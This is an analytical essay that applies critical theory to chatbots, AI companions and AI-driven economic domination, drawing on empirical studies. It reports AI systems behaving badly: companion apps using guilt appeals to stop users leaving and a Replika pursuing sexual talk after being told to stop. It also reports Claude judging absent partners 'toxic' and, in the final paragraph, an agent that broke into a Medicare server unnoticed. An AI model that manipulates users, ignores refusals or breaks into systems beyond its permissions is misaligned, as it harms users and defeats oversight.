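Most conversations with chatbots have no group or mediator. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million of them, from Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. In a sample that people also rated, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

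Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers, gives these approximate rates in its summary:

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For moral judgements, "mild" means that a user occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion. "Moderate" means that the user regularly treats it as an arbiter, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". "Severe" means that the user relies on it systematically, for instance saying they trust only its ethical guidance. At the same rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 of these severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on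 one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These ratings measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of someone adopting a moral judgement that was not really their own, though a transcript would seldom reveal one. They did find people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

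Monti worries about companies pushing their values on the public, but in this study users themselves mostly asked for the verdicts. They seldom argued with the answers, and gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. The worry about colonisation is still relevant, because a company that trains its models on such ratings, or keeps customers by pleasing them, has a commercial reason to supply verdicts that people like. The study cannot show that this happened. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who gave ratings or what they chose to rate.

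The researchers' remedy also differs from Habermas's. They treat values as something each person must discover for themselves, so their ideal chatbot helps users clarify what they already care about. Habermas thought people need others to criticise how they understand their own needs. A friend who is asked "Am I wrong?" should sometimes say yes, and a chatbot that always returned the question would never give the user that criticism.

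The most common moral judgements in these conversations were about other people in the user's life. Claude described some users' partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships on that basis. The partners were not there to dispute the facts, the standard they were judged by or the users' motives.

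## What do AI companions do to relations between people?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, lover or mentor. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that one service, Character.AI, has 28 million active users, and cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used a companion at least once. Within critical theory, Axel Honneth's theory of recognition bears most directly on these products, because it is about what people need from one another.

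### Love, rights and esteem

In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), Honneth described three ways people affirm each other. Family, friends and lovers give love, meaning care for a person's needs and feelings, and people who receive it learn to trust that their needs matter. The law gives people rights as equals who can make decisions and claims, which supports their self-respect. Colleagues and communities give esteem for what a person contributes. One kind can't make up for the lack of another. For example, a nurse working abroad may have a loving family and grateful patients but no right to change employers.

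In lectures at Berkeley in 2005, published in *Reification* (Honneth, 2006), Honneth later described a more basic form of recognition, arguing that people have to be affected by one another before they can know facts about one another. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, someone who tells an injured friend "I know you're in pain" is offering sympathy rather than reporting a finding. This recognition doesn't have to be friendly, since two neighbours who curse each other over a fence still take each other's words as calling for an answer.

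Honneth calls it reification when people forget this. He thought Lukács had used the word too widely, for almost any detached view of a person. By that standard, a surgeon would reify a patient by concentrating on an artery. For Honneth, the surgeon does so only if she loses sight of why the artery matters. He compares this to a tennis player so intent on winning that she forgets her opponent is her best friend, for whose sake she took up the game. Prejudice can also lead to reification, when beliefs about a group lead people to deny what they would otherwise feel.

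A companion company could easily make the mistake of paying attention only to how many subscribers renew. This could happen even to a company that started the way the one behind the companion app Replika did. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died.

Reification means treating people as things, so someone who treats a chatbot as a person is not reifying anybody. Honneth's theory suggests looking instead at how the user treats their friends. A person used to a companion that is always cheerful and available might stop noticing when a quiet friend needs something from them.

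### Can a companion give recognition if it can't withhold it?

Honneth took much of his theory from Hegel, who argued that a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's recognition because the slave is not free to refuse it. A similar objection applies to AI companions. If the software would have been just as warm to anyone, the user learns nothing about themselves from its warmth.

This is a good objection about esteem. If a companion admires every poem, its praise gives a poet no reason to think a particular poem is good. But engineers could build a stricter companion, and current models can often tell a correct proof from a flawed one, so their approval can be evidence that the work is good. A mathematician whose proof passes a computer check may still want colleagues to find it interesting.

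The objection is much weaker for love. Parents love a newborn before it has done anything to earn their love, and nobody values that love less as a result. Honneth's own account of love, which draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, suggests that love depends instead on the other person's independence. An infant gradually discovers that its mother has a life of her own, and that she comes back even after it has raged at her. Her attention means something partly because she could be doing something else. An AI companion has nothing else to do when it listens. One study of Reddit posts found that men enjoyed training a Replika "girlfriend" but also wanted her to be a little spontaneous and sassy. Programming a companion to refuse now and then would not make it independent, because its resistance would be another feature that customers could adjust to their liking.

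An AI companion can't grant users rights, but the company that runs it can fail to respect their rights. In a study of Google Play reviews, roughly 800 reports described Replika characters bringing up sex uninvited and ignoring commands to stop. Users whose refusals were ignored had to turn to the company.

Jacobs (2024), in *Digital loneliness*, uses Honneth's theory to argue that companions give only an illusion of recognition, because they are not subjects and so cannot recognise anyone. This claim depends on the unsettled question of consciousness, but her argument about loneliness does not. Jacobs treats loneliness as a sign that something has gone wrong between people, since lonely people have often been ignored or shunned. A companion may ease the feeling but leave the person just as excluded. Jacobs accepts companions for limited use, like a plaster cast worn until the bone heals,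 but prefers technology that leads back to other people, such as the phone game *Pokémon Go*, which got some people who had been withdrawn for years to go outside and play with others.

### A girlfriend for a dollar a minute

In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, an American influencer with about 1.8 million Snapchat followers, began charging a dollar a minute for conversations with CarynAI, a chatbot that imitated her voice and personality. *Fortune* reported that it took in about $72,000 in its first week of testing, almost all of it from men. Marjorie presented it as a step towards curing loneliness. Its conversations soon became sexually explicit, which she said she had not intended, and it closed within about a year.

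CarynAI is an unusually clear case of what Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, call the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Users want to be less lonely, but the company can profit from their staying lonely. Muldoon and Parke build on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that keeps a person from getting what they hoped to gain from it. They argue that companions encourage such attachments by responding warmly to everything users confide, which makes the habit hard to break. Only the user can be hurt in this relationship, and the company can change the companion's character whenever it likes. Users may also neglect the difficult work of getting on with people, and become worse at it.

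Evidence supports parts of this. When Replika's owner, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide-prevention information. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One companion replied to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics made people stay longer.

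Honneth's idea of forgetfulness doesn't fit these goodbyes well, because the guilt appeals work only when their designers understand users' feelings. Forgetfulness may describe a manager who looks only at renewal figures, but it doesn't describe deliberate manipulation.

The business argument also needs some adjustment. CarynAI cost a dollar a minute, so it lost $60 in income for every hour that a customer spent with friends instead. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps make about three cents per hour of use. Most of this comes from subscriptions, and a subscriber who talks for an extra hour pays nothing more but uses more computing power. The company therefore needs customers to stay subscribed, but not to talk for longer. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of company and customer can partly overlap. They expect the apps to turn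 to advertising, which Ark thinks could increase income per hour fivefold, and which would directly reward long conversations.

Muldoon and Parke go beyond the ordinary complaint about addictive apps and ask why AI companions have so many potential customers. They point to cuts in mental health care, community services and welfare, which leave people to deal with loneliness by buying something. They also argue that companies give companions feminine or "exotic" traits associated with service, and that men who get used to a partner who always gives way may come to expect the same of women. That last effect is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

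### Does the user lose dignity?

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, object to companions even when these make people happier. They take their idea of dignity from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose best-known example is a person standing on someone else's foot. The owner of the foot doesn't have to plead or explain that pain is bad. They can simply demand that the other person move. In doing so, they claim authority over the other person, and they also treat that person as someone who can understand a demand and make demands in return.

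They argue that a chatbot can't take part in this exchange, so a user who treats it as a partner grants it an authority that it can't grant back. They compare this with the story that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul and have senators heed its opinions. A senator who deferred to the horse would have lowered himself. Asking a chatbot for a weather forecast does no such harm, because the user is only giving a command. Companions are the extreme case, since their purpose is for the user to act as if sympathy and respect went both ways. Relieving loneliness doesn't justify using one, because putting one's interests before one's dignity is a standard example of lacking self-respect.

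It's doubtful that talking to something as a partner involves submitting to it. People talk to babies, dogs and the dead without expecting equal treatment, and nobody thinks a widow who says goodnight to a photograph has demeaned herself. A companion's user may also know that it's a pretence and enjoy it. Van der Rijt and colleagues reply that many users can't maintain this detachment because the product is designed to break it down. That is a reason to worry about deception, but being deceived is different from degrading oneself.

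The example of Caligula's horse supports a narrower conclusion. Caligula, rather than the horse, humiliated the senators, because he had the power to make them play along. Similarly, a passenger who has to explain a cancelled train to an apologetic chatbot has a complaint against the railway company. Someone who freely chooses an AI companion is in a different position, unless, as Muldoon and Parke suggest, they had nobody else to talk to.

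### What happened when researchers tested it

Controlled trials should show whether AI companions replace human contact as quickly as some critics fear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the largest trial discussed here in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it from 1 to 5.

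By the end of the study, people were slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every group used it, and holidays or the time of year could explain both.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier (0.03), with less human contact (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more compulsive use (0.04). These effects are small, and the researchers did not control how long anyone talked, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* mentions a year-long study of more than 2,000 people in which chatbot use was linked to later loneliness and loneliness to later chatbot use.

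Fang and colleagues' randomised comparisons are more informative, and they don't consistently show more harm from more intimacy. People assigned to personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose freely (0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). For the same amount of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text, although these differences faded among heavy users. The average participant talked for only about five minutes a day, so the results are limited evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

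Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in social health, measured by an 18-item questionnaire with questions about friendships, family and belonging, or in loneliness, measured by a 20-item one. After one and two weeks, the Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

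Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey were still playing, while only 22% of the Replika users were still chatting. By this measure the games were more habit-forming. But the researchers had recruited and paid these people, who had not gone looking for a companion, so the trial is a poor way to find out how people who depend on AI companions use them.

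Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to attribute humanlike qualities to the chatbot Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Those who did so reported a bigger effect on their relationships (0.52), usually a good one, yet their social health scores were no different. Either the questionnaire missed real improvements or these users overestimated Replika's effect.

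A 2026 trial compared texting a chatbot with texting another person, the comparison that matters most for recognition theory. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by around 9% according to 404 Media. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to it.

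Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that this explains the result, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This fits Honneth's theory, which implies that people need to be of use to somebody as well as to receive care. Pairing students with each other also meant that each conversation could help two lonely students instead of one.

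De Freitas points out weaknesses in the comparison. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The other student could also introduce the participant to more friends, which might have helped more than the texting. Students live among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

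### The case for companions

De Freitas has also produced some of the best evidence that companions can help. He and his colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. This is compatible with the Canadian result if a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a fortnight. In another trial, students who used a wellbeing companion for six weeks felt better, and more connected to their university, than students without it.

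Some users report much larger benefits. In one survey of Replika users, 3% said the chatbot had helped keep them from suicide. A survey can't establish what they would otherwise have done, but the reported benefit is serious enough to include even though the average effect on loneliness is close to zero.

Long-term users of companions also describe attachments that a three-week trial with recruited strangers is unlikely to produce. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

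*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Reddit post by a Replika user who knew that their companion was a program. "My AI was real to me," the user wrote. They worried about what would happen to it if they were ever unable to log in. The companion had told them it would be alone. They wanted to make sure it would be all right but did not know how, and they had not been able to face talking to it since the thought occurred to them.

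This user felt needed and was trying to live up to that, so they would probably disagree that companions give people no chance to give something back. De Freitas thinks that companions draw on people's urge to look after others as well as their need for comfort, which makes leaving doubly hard. Companions could also displace human relationships in another way, because people may have only so much care to give, and some may give it to software that does not need it instead of to a lonely neighbour who does.

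### What a trial of individuals can't show

All these trials compare people who live among the same kinds of friends, with the same ideas of what friends are for. They can therefore show how a companion affects its user, but not what happens when most people have one. Suppose someone rings a friend at midnight after a bad day. At present the friend may be tired but will probably understand. If most people had companions, the friend might wonder why the caller hadn't talked to one instead, and the caller might feel embarrassed to ask for help. This would affect even people who had never used a companion. A trial with a few hundred strangers scattered across a country would miss this effect, because their friends' expectations would not have changed.

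In the survey of American teenagers, a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a conversation about something important or serious, which suggests that habits are changing. But some of them may have had nobody suitable to talk to, and the survey can't show whether their friends now expect less of each other.

Researchers can study whole groups instead of individuals. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in the mid-2000s, and in 2022 Luca Braghieri and colleagues used this to compare students at colleges with and without it. They found that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Researchers could test companions in a similar way by offering them to all the students in some halls of residence and none in others. The most useful questions would be how often students turn to their friends and whether those friends respond. Critical theorists who say that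 companions are changing the norms of friendship can fairly reply that the existing trials don't test this, but they still have to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

### What do users owe the models?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November, *Business Standard* reported. The rule applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that they are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot, he has since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

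Suleyman's warning is mainly about training, and a company can stop customers from tormenting a chatbot without teaching the chatbot that it deserves protection. Such a rule need not assume that models feel anything. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and someone could defend Anthropic's rule in the same way, though the trials described above did not test whether cruelty to chatbots has this effect. Honneth offers a different reason, arguing that recognising other people includes respecting what things mean to them, so someone who wrecks a companion another person loves has wronged that person. This doesn't cover private cruelty to a chatbot that nobody else cares about, where it matters whether the model can suffer.

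Concern for a chatbot's feelings might restrain a cruel user, but it can also keep a kind user from logging off. In both cases, the company that makes the chatbot decides how much it appears to feel.

### Recognition that keeps people in their place

Honneth usually treats recognition as making people freer. Rutherford (2026), in *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming*, argues that this view neglects power, because recognition can also be a means of domination. Critics call such recognition ideological. A familiar example is the praise housewives once received for their devotion. The praise may have been sincere, but it made it harder for them to ask for anything else.

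Honneth answered this objection in an essay on recognition and ideology. He suggested that recognition is ideological when the institutions behind it do not deliver what it promises, as when a firm calls its staff entrepreneurs but gives them no say in their work. Rutherford thinks such tests can't reliably identify ideology, and blames Honneth's focus on dealings between people, which obscures how markets and other social systems shape those dealings.

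Honneth's test would catch a companion product that promised friendship and delivered guilt appeals. But suppose an employer gives overworked staff a companion that listens patiently every evening, never passes on what they say and makes them feel better. This companion would pass the test, because it promised only to listen and it does. The staff may then complain less to one another, and the employer can leave their hours as they are.

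## When AI takes part in domination, who or what dominates?

An employer who offers overworked staff an AI companion instead of shorter hours may not be free to shorten them, because a rival could then undercut the firm. The dominating party could be the employer, who sets the hours, or the courts and other employers, who make it hard for the staff to refuse. It could also be competition, which nobody controls. Each answer rests on a theory of domination, and the choice between them affects the remedy, because staff can bargain with an employer but not with a market.

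### Power that nobody can contest

Monti applied Philip Pettit's definition of domination to chatbots' vocabulary. Pettit calls his theory republican because it goes back to the Roman contrast between citizens and slaves. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference, but still has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit concludes that to be free, people must not only be left alone but also have some control over anyone with the power to interfere with them.

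In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) applies the theory to machine learning systems such as a bank's loan software, which compares new applicants with earlier borrowers. Someone who wants a loan depends on the bank and the software's developers, and Maas argues that this dependence gives them power over her. That power becomes domination to the extent that she cannot hold them to account. The problem is more serious if there is only one bank, or if she needs the money for a home rather than for spare cash. It is less serious if the bank appoints somebody to answer for the software's decisions.

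Maas blames the technology for part of the problem. If the bank rejected most earlier applicants from one postcode, the software may learn to reject new ones from there, and the staff may not be able to tell why. But a human loan officer who doesn't have to give reasons has the same power. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, accepts that explanations are not enough, since a dictator could explain every decree and still be a dictator. Applicants also need a way to change decisions, so Maas wants laws that give the public "participation teeth", meaning a say in the design and use of these systems that developers cannot ignore.

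The theory is harder to apply to software that many people made. A bank's system may include free code by strangers who have never heard of the bank. Maas replies that no single programmer has much influence, but that all these people together have power over applicants. Pettit, however, holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a government, can dominate, and strangers who have never met don't form an agent. The bank is an agent, so applicants still have somebody to complain about. In other cases, the power may depend on people who are not acting together.

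### The people and rules that hold it up

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis deals with this difficulty in *The Capitalist Cage* (2021) by adding a third party. One party has power, another is subject to it, and what he calls regulators keep the arrangement in place. Regulators can be people or social norms. Before 1870, for example, English law generally gave a married woman's wages to her husband. He could promise not to touch them, but a court would have taken his side if he changed his mind, and neighbours might have told her to obey. His power over her depended on what these people would do, whether or not they wished her harm.

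Vrousalis uses this idea to explain how employers can dominate workers as a group without having a common plan. A worker can leave any one employer, but the courts protect every employer's property, and someone without property still has to work for one of them.

The same reasoning applies to the loan. An applicant rejected by one bank may find that the next bank uses the same software. The second bank does not intend to help the first, but it makes the first bank's refusal harder to escape.

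This approach risks counting almost anyone as a regulator. A judge who orders an eviction and a taxpayer who helps fund the court both contribute to a landlord's power, but the judge could sometimes decide otherwise, while one taxpayer's refusal would change nothing. The idea is most useful for finding third parties who could weaken someone's power by acting differently.

### Compulsion without a commander

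Marx thought that capitalism could usually make people work without physical force. Once most people have no land or tools of their own, they have to find an employer. He called this pressure "the mute compulsion of economic relations". Mau (2021), in *‘The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations’*, distinguishes it from violence and ideology. This economic power works on people's surroundings instead of on their bodies or beliefs. For example, an employer who wants staff at their desks by six could send guards to force them, or persuade them that early rising is a virtue, but usually needs to do neither because the staff have rent to pay.

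Mau calls this power impersonal partly because workers depend on employers in general rather than on a particular one. It runs both vertically, between owners and workers, and horizontally, between firms that have to keep up with one another.

In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone argued that capitalism dominates everyone, including owners, through pressures that people create together by producing for the market. Mau agrees that owners are under pressure too, but objects that theorists like Postone often play down class. Mau argues that markets could not rule a whole society unless most people had to sell their labour to live. When a firm fails, for example, its owner loses an investment and may have to start selling their labour to live, as the workers already did.

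Republicans and Marxists can disagree about whether more competition between banks is good for the loan applicant. For Maas, she is less dominated if she has several banks to choose from. For Mau, competition leaves each bank less room to do as it likes, including being lenient. Both can be right, because a second bank protects her from a loan officer's spite, but competition may push both banks to buy the same cheap screening software.

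### Ten hours, then five

Suppose building a small website takes most firms 10 hours, and each hour of work corresponds to £10 of the price, so they charge £100. They pay their staff £6 an hour and, for simplicity, have no other costs. Then one firm starts using AI, which cuts the work to 5 hours. It charges £90, the equivalent of 9 hours, and takes customers from its rivals. By the time nearly all of them have adopted AI too, the price has fallen to £50.

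| Firm | Hours | Wages | Price | Profit per website | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm before AI | 10 | £60 | £100 | £40 | £4 |
| First firm to adopt AI | 5 | £30 | £90 | £60 | £12 |
| Any firm once nearly all have adopted it | 5 | £30 | £50 | £20 | £4 |
| A firm that still has not adopted it | 10 | £60 | £50 | −£10 | −£1 |

The first firm triples its profit per hour, but only until the others adopt the same method. Profit then returns to £4 an hour, although each hour produces twice as much as before. Postone compared this pattern to a treadmill. A firm that keeps the old method loses £10 on every website. Nobody ordered the industry to change, but each firm had a sensible reason to adopt the new method.

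Much of this follows from ordinary competition alone. A firm with lower costs can cut its price and still make money. Its rivals lose customers, and its advantage disappears as they copy its methods. Economists who reject Marx's entire theory of value accept this.

The exact price of £50 depends on Marx's labour theory of value, because it assumes that the price falls in proportion to the hours worked. Most economists would expect the price to fall until it just covered wages, equipment and a normal return on the money invested. That might be £35 if the equipment was cheap, or £70 if it was expensive. At £70 the old method would still earn £10 per website, so a firm could refuse AI and survive. Even a Marxist therefore needs to check the costs in a particular industry to know how strongly competition compels firms to use AI.

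Marx's claim that the £4 comes from the workers' unpaid labour and that machines add nothing to it also depends on the theory. He thought employers as a group could still gain in another way, which he called relative surplus value and which *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) explains. If AI makes food and clothes cheaper, £5 might buy what £6 used to. Employers could then cut the hourly wage to £5 without making anyone poorer, and keep £5 of each hour's £10 instead of £4. This step also assumes that wages stay close to the cost of living. Workers with a strong union or scarce skills might keep the £6 and live better.

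We can't tell from either theory of prices whether a firm that has to adopt AI is dominated. A farmer whose crops fail in a drought also has no choice, and nobody would call that domination. Marxists can reply that people make markets and could change them together, for instance by agreeing on minimum standards. This is a good reply, but it leaves out the customers, who now pay half as much for a website. The same people may lose from competition as workers and gain from it as customers.

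The example also leaves out the company that sells the AI. Suppose it starts charging £15 per website once all the firms rely on it. Each firm's profit falls to £5, but going back to the old method would mean losing £10, so they pay. They may later pass the charge on to their customers by raising prices. Nobody ordered the firms to adopt AI, but they now depend on a supplier that can set its terms. Pettit would call this domination if the firms had no other supplier and no way to contest the price.

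### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and data from 802 developers at the company. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

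The email had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company at once, the researchers estimate that AI increased output about 1.5 times. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. They don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting up their work, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

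Labour process theory, a branch of Marxism that studies what happens inside the workplace, helps work out who had power here. It starts from the problem that an employer who has bought people's time still has to get work out of them. In the 1970s Harry Braverman argued that managers do this by taking over the planning and leaving workers with small, repetitive tasks. Qin and Cheon explain that later writers thought his account made workers look too passive. Andrew Friedman described a second strategy, responsible autonomy, in which managers let workers decide how to do their jobs so that they will use their initiative to serve the firm's goals. Michael Burawoy found machine-shop workers treating their quotas as a game, which gave them satisfaction and got the employer more work.

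The software company was closer to Friedman's description than to Braverman's. It paid for AI tools without limiting their use and let developers decide how to work with them. AI wrote much of the code, which left developers more time for the planning that Braverman thought managers would take from them. Managers also returned to programming, and their output rose the most when they adopted AI, by about 86%. But the CTO still decided what counted as success. The monthly score for merged pull requests somewhat resembles Burawoy's quotas, although He and colleagues did not study whether developers enjoyed trying to beat it.

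The reviewers had a harder time. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

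The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands, would not appear in these figures. Deciding whether a program is good enough is skilled work, and reviewers did less of it per change. In that respect, Braverman's prediction fits the reviewers better than the developers who wrote with AI, although many people at the company probably did both jobs.

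It would also be hard to go back to checking all the code by hand. Marx used the term real subsumption for when an employer rebuilds the work so thoroughly that it cannot continue without the employer's equipment. A company that merges three times as much code as before would need far more reviewers to do without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern across 224 organisations. Human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. But people continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The gap between AI and other changes disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a small number of very active people accounted for much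 of the gap.

### Who dominated the developers?

On the republican account, any domination would lie in the CTO's power over the staff. A target is not domination in itself, since employees might be able to object to it, vote on it through a union, or ignore it. Much depends on what happened to people who didn't want to use AI. He and colleagues don't report any punishments, but after February 2026 only 36 developers in their sample were working without AI. Those 36 may have been free to refuse, or may not yet have been under pressure. The reviewers have a stronger complaint, because merging code counted toward the target and checking it did not. A reviewer who read everything carefully would have held up colleagues who were trying to reach the target.

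On Vrousalis's account, other employers matter. Around the same time, Shopify told its staff that using AI well was "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. A developer who disliked the target could resign, but might face the same demand in the next job. Shopify's managers had probably never thought about this company's staff, yet their policy made the CTO's target harder to refuse.

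On the impersonal account, the CTO set the target because of competition. The company sells software to other businesses and might lose customers to a competitor that could add features twice as fast. This is plausible, but the study contains no evidence about the CTO's reasons. Managers also copy each other because a policy is fashionable or because investors like to hear about it. To show that competition compelled the company, researchers would have to find out whether similar companies without a target lost business. An increase in merged pull requests is not enough, because it doesn't measure whether the company kept or gained customers.

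The republican account is the best supported of the three in this case because a specific person sent the email. But it is also the least complete, since it can't explain why so many firms made the same demand within a few months. If the company's competitors really were doubling their output, I doubt that a more polite CTO, or even a staff vote on the target, would change much.

### Losing control without Marx

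*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar compulsion without using Marx or his theory of value. It observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach households, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

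Competition drives this process, as in the website example. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that leaves decisions to AI, and may go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The software company's reviewers are a small example of how oversight can shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it.

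A Marxist who thinks that employers already dominate workers would reject Kulveit and colleagues' premise that the present economy serves people fairly well. But their account handles full automation better than Marx's labour theory of value does. If building a website took no human work, Marx's theory would imply that the website had no value and earned no profit. Yet a firm that owned scarce computer chips or cheap electricity could still charge for it. Owners would continue to compete with each other, and people with only their labour to sell would have lost their main way of putting pressure on owners, which is to stop working. Mau's analysis of class fits this situation better than the labour theory of value does, because it is based on who owns what people need to live.

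In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of this kind treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to influence politicians, but little that would slow the process down. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023, and the different laws of Europe, China and the United States. People may even react before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take over, their protests and laws could change how companies develop it, a possibility Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

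The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition, which is a social mechanism, in some detail, so their scenario is not just about technology. But they say much less about organised resistance. Braverman's critics made the same complaint about him fifty years ago, and labour process theory improved when Friedman and Burawoy studied what workers did.

The examples of resistance also support Kulveit and colleagues in one respect. The writers could win concessions because the studios still needed their scripts. The machine-breakers had less to bargain with, and the power looms stayed. If resistance works mainly while employers need people, it is more likely to succeed before AI can do their jobs than after. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and by then a strike might no longer disrupt much.

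### Could an AI system dominate anyone?

Kulveit and colleagues expect some power to pass to AI systems themselves, not only to their owners. Some sociologists think this has already happened. Airoldi (2023), in *Computational authority in platform society*, attributes several kinds of power over people to machine learning systems, including "opaque coercion", and quotes Latour's advice to include non-human things in any explanation of domination. But domination can depend on things that hold no power themselves. A prison depends on its locks, for example, but the governor who holds the keys has power over the prisoners.

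In republican theory, an AI system could dominate people only if it were an agent that could interfere in their choices and that they had no control over. It would not have to be conscious, any more than a company does. Maas sometimes writes that AI systems have arbitrary power over citizens, but usually includes their developers and the organisations that use them. Including them is right for the loan software, which the bank can switch off. It would be wrong for a system that pursued its own goals, that people depended on, and that its owner could no longer correct. The agent that broke into the Medicare server met part of this description while nobody at OpenAI had noticed, but OpenAI could still shut it down, and Australians did not depend on it for anything.

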